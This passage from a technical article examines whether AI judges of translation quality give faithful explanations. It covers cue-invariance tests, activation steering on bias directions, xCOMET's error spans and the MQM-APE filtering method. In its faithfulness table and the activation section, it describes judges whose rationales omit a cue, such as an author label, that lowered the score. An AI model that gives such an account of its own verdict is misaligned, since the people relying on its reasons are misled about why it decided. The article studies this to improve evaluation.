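2. The notes are locked, so the judge can't edit them. Using only these notes, it scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
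3. The scores are added up, normally with equal weights, and the summary with the higher total wins. The judge then writes one sentence of justification based on the notes.

With weights $w_c$, the total for summary $s_i$ is

$$\text{total}(s_i) = \sum_c w_c \cdot \text{score}_c(s_i)$$

If one summary scores 4, 4, 3 and 5 and the other scores 4, 3, 4 and 5, both total 16 and the verdict is a tie.

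With this procedure, the judges declared ties in 82% to 94% of comparisons without labels, and in nearly the same share with labels. The remaining verdicts split almost evenly between the two summaries. After the correct labels appeared, the judges revised 5% to 22% of their verdicts, compared with 76% to 85% under the simple prompt.

The procedure also reduced the effect of padding one summary with redundant text. Padding moved at most 2% of the verdicts towards the longer summary, compared with 4% to 11% under the simple prompt. It had the most effect under a prompt that named the four criteria without locking any evidence, where it moved 9% to 14%. Naming criteria may give a judge more ways to praise the longer text.

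These results don't show that the procedure makes a good judge, because a judge that always declared a tie would be perfectly stable and would nearly always agree with people on these pairs. The procedure still needs to be tested on pairs where one summary is better. In a separate comparison with older summarising programs, the judges almost always preferred the language model's summary, but Tapwal and colleagues don't specify which procedure they used.

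Labels can also affect which passages the judge quotes, because in the published prompt they appear beside the summaries while the judge writes its notes, before the lock takes effect. If a developer knows a label is irrelevant, deleting it is simpler and safer. A procedure like this is more useful against length or a confident tone, which a developer can't remove without rewriting the text.

### Stability is not the same as faithfulness

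A judge can have either cue invariance or faithfulness without the other, though Tapwal and colleagues describe cue invariance as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. The table shows four judges, each given a label that names a student as the author of a translation.

| Effect of the label on the score | What the rationale says about it | Cue-invariant? | Faithful about the label? |
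|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Lowers it by 20 points | The label lowered the score | No | Yes |
| Lowers it by 20 points | Nothing | No | No, if read as a full account |
| None | The label lowered the score | No | No |

The second judge is biased, but a developer who reads its rationale will learn of the bias. The change in its rationale counts as a fault under cue invariance but as a success under the acknowledgement rate. The fourth judge shows why a mention isn't always a good sign, and Qwen3's frequent remarks about ethnicity might be an example.

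The first judge is faithful about the label but could be unfaithful about other cues. For example, it might score translations by length but explain every score in terms of accuracy. Varying the label would not expose this, because the judge's verdicts and rationales would stay the same. A stability test covers only the cues that its designers vary.

It is still sensible to aim for verdicts that don't change with cues such as the author's name, since a judge that ignores the name is better than one that reports using it. Rationales should be evaluated by whether they change when the causes of the verdict change.

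### What internal activations add

All these tests compare inputs and outputs. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, looked for the effect of cues inside three open models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B. Their cues included a "GPT-2:" label in front of an answer and a note that 87% of reviewers had found it unhelpful. The method works as follows:

1. The judge scores the same answer with and without the cue.
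2. At each layer of the network, the researchers record the activation just before the judge gives its score, and subtract the version without the cue from the version with it.
3. From many pairs in which the cue clearly changed the score, they estimate a common direction $v$.
4. They change the activation $h$ at one layer and let the model finish its calculation:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ adds the direction to an answer that has no cue, and a negative $\alpha$ removes it from one that has.

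Adding the direction made the judge score clean answers as if they contained the cue. Removing it brought the scores of answers with the cue close to normal. Random directions of the same length had less than a tenth of the effect, and directions from other cues had half of it or less. This is good evidence that the direction can control the score, and that the result isn't just due to disturbing the network.

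The interventions are weaker evidence about how the cue normally works. Some were more than 30 times as strong as others, and a strong intervention may put the network in a state that no real text would produce. Xu and colleagues claim only that the direction is sufficient to change the score, not that the judge normally uses it or has no other way to reach a score.

Activations can also help identify the individual verdicts that a cue has lowered. On three benchmarks not used to find the directions, a simple predictor based on activations reached an AUC of 0.82. Given one affected and one unaffected verdict, it would correctly tell which was which 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model that saw only the text reached an AUC of 0.63.

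Detecting that a cue was present was much easier, with an AUC of about 0.97. A cue often shows up in the activations without changing the score. A faithful rationale should report the cues that influenced the verdict, not every cue the network detected.

In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues had the judges score without writing reasoning, so the results don't show whether rationales are faithful. But the method could change a cue's influence while the judge reads exactly the same words, which tests on text can't do. If removing the direction raises a score from 4 to 6, a rationale for the 4 that cites only factual errors has omitted something that influenced the score. The method requires access to the model's activations, which companies don't normally give to users of commercial judges.

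## Whether the marked errors account for the score

When a judge marks errors and also gives a score, readers can safely treat the marks as the explanation of the score only if a program computed the score from them. Even then, the calculation doesn't show why the judge made each mark. If the model sets the score itself, the score may not follow from the marks, though readers naturally assume it does.

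### Computed scores and separate scores

In its 2026 competition, WMT automatically converts entrants' error spans into scores and enters those scores in the score prediction task. Entrants can instead submit separate scores, which don't have to follow from their spans.

Even a computed score doesn't always depend on every mark. In the version of the formula that *MQM-APE* uses, a critical error deducts 25 points and no translation can lose more than 25, so once a judge has marked one critical error, its other marks don't affect the score. This probably happened often with Tower-7B, a small translation model that marked an average of 0.85 critical errors per segment.

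xCOMET predicts scores directly as well as marking errors. Guerreiro and colleagues report a strong correlation between the direct predictions and the score computed from the marks. This is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems. A network trained on human scores and human marks will give bad translations low scores and many marks, whether or not the marked words are what lowered the score.

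*The Inside Story* (2023) highlighted the words that seemed to drive each score from COMET, an evaluator that gives only a score. In one German translation, the highlighted words were correct and the only major error was "griffen", but COMET gave a low score of 0.68. The paper calls this score faithful to the highlights, although experts would disagree with COMET's assessment. The low score does fit the highlights, but to show that the highlighted words caused it, someone would have to change them and see whether the score rises.

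### xCOMET's marks on good translations

A September 2026 analysis in *In the Blind* shows that an evaluator's marked errors can fit its own scores yet differ greatly from the errors people mark. For each paragraph in WMT 2025 data, the analysis took the translation that people had rated highest. These 1,409 translations averaged 94.2 out of 100 on the ESA scale, but xCOMET gave them an average of 0.517 out of 1. xCOMET marked 6.77 errors per paragraph, while one round of human annotation marked 0.72.

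In the 542 translations with at least one human mark, xCOMET found 859 of the 1,874 human spans (45.8%). Of its own 4,433 marks, 878 (19.8%) landed on a human span. A single round of human marking averaged 0.72 marks per paragraph, too few to produce the human total, so the total presumably combines several rounds. Even fewer of xCOMET's marks would have landed on spans from any one round.

In all seven language pairs, xCOMET marked fewer minor errors where people marked more errors. This may be partly because xCOMET merges neighbouring errors under the most severe label, so a worse translation can end up with fewer minor errors and more major ones. xCOMET's total number of marks correlated slightly better with the human counts, from −0.08 for English to Chinese to 0.43 for English to Russian.

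The number of errors that humans marked correlated with the human ESA scores at −0.69, even though ESA annotators set the score themselves. For xCOMET's marks, the correlation with the human scores was −0.14.

xCOMET's marks may still be faithful. It marked many errors in these translations and scored them low, so the marks may well reflect what lowered its scores. Even so, they would be of little use to a translator, because about four out of five are on words that no annotator marked. Some of those may be real errors that the annotators missed, but most probably aren't, given how good the translations are.

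The score and the marks can also miss the same error. When the researchers needed a Kazakh translation of a film dialogue, the candidate that xCOMET scored highest was in fluent Russian. They found that fluent text in the wrong language also tends to get few error marks.

### Errors that cancel out

Suppose a translation reads "The train leave at nine from platform three." An expert marks "leave" as a minor grammar error. A model misses that error but marks "platform" as a minor terminology error, although the word is fine.

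| Annotator | Marked text | MQM score | Span F-score against the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | leave | 1 | |
| Model | platform | 1 | 0 |

The model's score is exactly right, and the one error it marked fully accounts for that score. But that mark is wrong, and the model missed the real error.

This could help explain why models do better on scores than on spans. *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, 2025) compares both people and automatic evaluators with one set of human MQM annotations, which it treats as the gold standard. No annotator contributed to more than one of the human sets.

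They used two measures. The first asks whether an evaluator ranks translation systems as the gold annotation does, and with similar confidence. For each pair of systems, a significance test gives a p-value for one being better than the other, and the evaluator earns

$$1 - |p_{\text{gold}} - p_{\text{evaluator}}|$$

If the two p-values are 0.02 and 0.10, it scores 0.92. The second measure takes pairs of translations of the same text and calculates the share that the evaluator puts in the gold order, including ties. The table shows both measures as percentages for the 2023 data.

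| Evaluator | Source of the score | English to German, systems | English to German, translations | Chinese to English, systems | Chinese to English, translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human set | Marks | 93.2 | 57.7 | 95.2 | 52.9 |
| Third human set | Marks | 93.5 | 58.4 | 95.5 | 51.7 |
| GEMBA-MQM | Marks | 94.5 | 58.5 | 93.2 | 52.8 |
| xCOMET, several models combined | Mostly direct | 92.2 | 61.0 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
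| MetricX-23 | Direct | 92.1 | 62.5 | 88.3 | 53.3 |

GEMBA-MQM is the most informative case because its score comes entirely from the errors GPT-4 marked, and it still did about as well as the people. MetricX-23 marks no errors, so its success on scores doesn't show how well models find errors.

Perrella and colleagues suggest, only as a hypothesis, that people keep their lead on spans but not on scores because errors cancel out in the scores. But people's errors cancel out too. A second expert who misses "leave" and objects to "platform" also gets the score right. Cancelling makes scores a less sensitive test, which could hide a human lead, but it doesn't by itself explain why a model would do better than people on scores.

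### Other explanations for the gap

Consistent over-marking is another possible cause. Suppose an expert marks one minor error in the first translation, two in the second and three in the third. A model marks all six but adds three false errors to each translation, for totals of four, five and six. Its totals rank the translations in the same order as the expert's, but only 6 of its 15 marks are correct, so its span F-score is 0.57.

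A measure of absolute agreement would detect this, and models do less well on such a measure. Almaghout and colleagues used one, Krippendorff's alpha, to compare scores on MQM annotations from the same year. People agreed with one another significantly more than any of four models agreed with them, except on Chinese to English, where Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people as much as they agreed with one another. These were different models, but the claim that models match people on scores evidently depends on whether only the order of the scores is compared.

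Severity probably matters as well, since models are much weaker on minor errors than on major ones. In a translation with one major and five minor errors, the major error makes up half of the MQM penalty. A model that finds only that error accounts for half of the penalty, but its recall is 17% when all errors count equally.

Proietti and colleagues give several reasons of their own for not concluding that models have reached human level:

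- The measure that compares individual translations favours evaluators with finely graded scores, and human annotators give coarse ones. This could explain MetricX's lead over people, but not GEMBA-MQM's results, because its scores are as coarse as theirs.
- Some human annotations may be poor. A fourth MQM set for English to German reached only 46.7% on individual translations. That test also had just 145 source segments.
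- The translations may be too easy to judge. On English to Spanish in 2024, an evaluator that assessed only fluency ranked the systems about as well as ESA annotators did, and it was better at ordering individual translations.
- An evaluator may have learned the habits of the people who made the gold annotation. Agreement with them would then rise without any improvement in judgement.

The last point would apply to spans as well as scores.

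### Keeping only the marks whose repair helps

*MQM-APE* tests each mark by correcting the error and checking whether the translation gets better. One language model does all the work:

1. It lists the errors in a translation, using the GEMBA-MQM prompt.
2. For each error separately, it rewrites the translation to correct that error.
3. It compares the rewritten translation with the original, once in each order to reduce the effect of position.
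4. A program discards the errors whose correction brought no improvement and computes the score from the rest.

If the model's correction of "leave" to "leaves" improves the sentence, the mark stays. If changing "platform" to "track" doesn't, the mark goes.

The researchers tested this with eight open models on translations from WMT 2022. The table shows four of the models. Precision is the share of the words a model marked that people had also marked.

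| Model | Marks per segment, before | Marks per segment, after | Precision before (%) | Precision after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.49 | 0.75 | 9.0 | 10.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.02 | 0.75 | 16.2 | 17.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 2.20 | 1.68 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Tower 7B | 2.00 | 0.83 | 17.2 | 17.5 |

The filter discarded many marks, but precision barely rose. For Llama 3 8B, if the marks were of similar length, about 7.6% of the words in discarded marks were real errors, compared with 10.4% in the marks it kept. The filter was only slightly more likely to remove false marks than real ones. The study doesn't report recall, which can't rise when marks are removed.

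Scores improved more clearly. Llama 3 8B's accuracy at ranking pairs of translation systems rose from 77.4% to 83.2%, though other models gained less and one gained nothing. Deleting marks at random made the scores of individual translations less accurate, so the improvement didn't come just from having fewer marks.

Using one model for every step limits which mistakes the filter can catch. The model may wrongly change "platform" to "track" and then, because of the same mistake, rate its own version higher. Using CometKiwi, a separate evaluator, for the comparison worked about as well and makes the check somewhat independent of the model.

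This procedure tests whether a mark points to something worth correcting. It doesn't test faithfulness, because the score before filtering came from all the marks, including those that the filter later discarded.

### Repairing an error and scoring again

A small change would turn this into a test of faithfulness for judges that set the score themselves. Instead of asking whether the repaired translation is better, researchers would have the same judge score it afresh, without seeing the original or its earlier marks. If $s(y)$ is the score of the translation and $y_i$ is the version with only error $i$ repaired, the effect of that error is

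$$\text{effect}_i = s(y_i) - s(y)$$

Suppose a judge marks all three errors in "I don't speak Spanish!" and gives it 25 out of 100. The prompt also contains a note that a free phone app made the translation.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| I don't speak Spanish! | 25 |
| We don't speak Spanish! | 30 |
| I don't speak Italian! | 70 |
| I don't speak Spanish. | 25 |
| We don't speak Italian. | 80 |

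"Spanish" accounts for most of the low score, and the exclamation mark apparently accounts for none of it. In the last row, which tests completeness, a correct translation still gets only 80, so the judge is deducting 20 points for something it didn't mark, perhaps the phone app.

No published study seems to have run this test on a judge that marks errors. *MQM-APE* comes closest. The post-editing experiments in *In the Blind* show the main practical difficulty: the editor can rewrite so much that a change in score is hard to attribute to the marked words. GPT-5.5 had to improve translations that xCOMET had marked. It changed 99.9% of the 3,277 documents, and the median similarity between the old and new versions was only 0.56. MetricX, which estimates errors on a scale where lower is better, rated the new versions worse on average, at 4.59 compared with 4.07 for the old ones.

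Asking for minimal edits didn't help much. The median similarity rose to 0.57, and xCOMET scored the edited version higher in only 31.6% of documents. It also marked slightly more errors than before, 9.28 per document instead of 8.95.

A program could allow changes only inside the marked span, but some repairs need changes elsewhere. In Italian, for example, replacing "I" with "we" also requires changing the verb. In *MQM-APE*, correcting one major error sometimes corrected others too, in which case the effect of several corrections would be attributed to one marked error.

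The score could also rise because the judge is biased towards the new wording, especially if the same model wrote it. Researchers could check this by having the model reword a correct, unmarked passage of similar length and subtracting any resulting rise. They would also need to score the unchanged translation several times, because a difference of five points may be random variation.

Researchers would also have to repair errors both individually and together, because one remaining error may be enough to keep the score low.

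False marks are harder to test because the marked text contains no error to correct. If changing "platform" to "track" raises the score, and rewording other correct passages doesn't, the judge penalised "platform", so its mark is faithful even though the word is correct.

Researchers could also leave the translation alone and edit the judge's list of errors. If the judge writes this list before its score, they can delete one entry and have the judge generate the score from the edited list, much as Lanham and colleagues altered a model's written reasoning. A higher score would show that the judge relies on its list. An unchanged score would be ambiguous, because the error is still in the translation and can affect the score directly.
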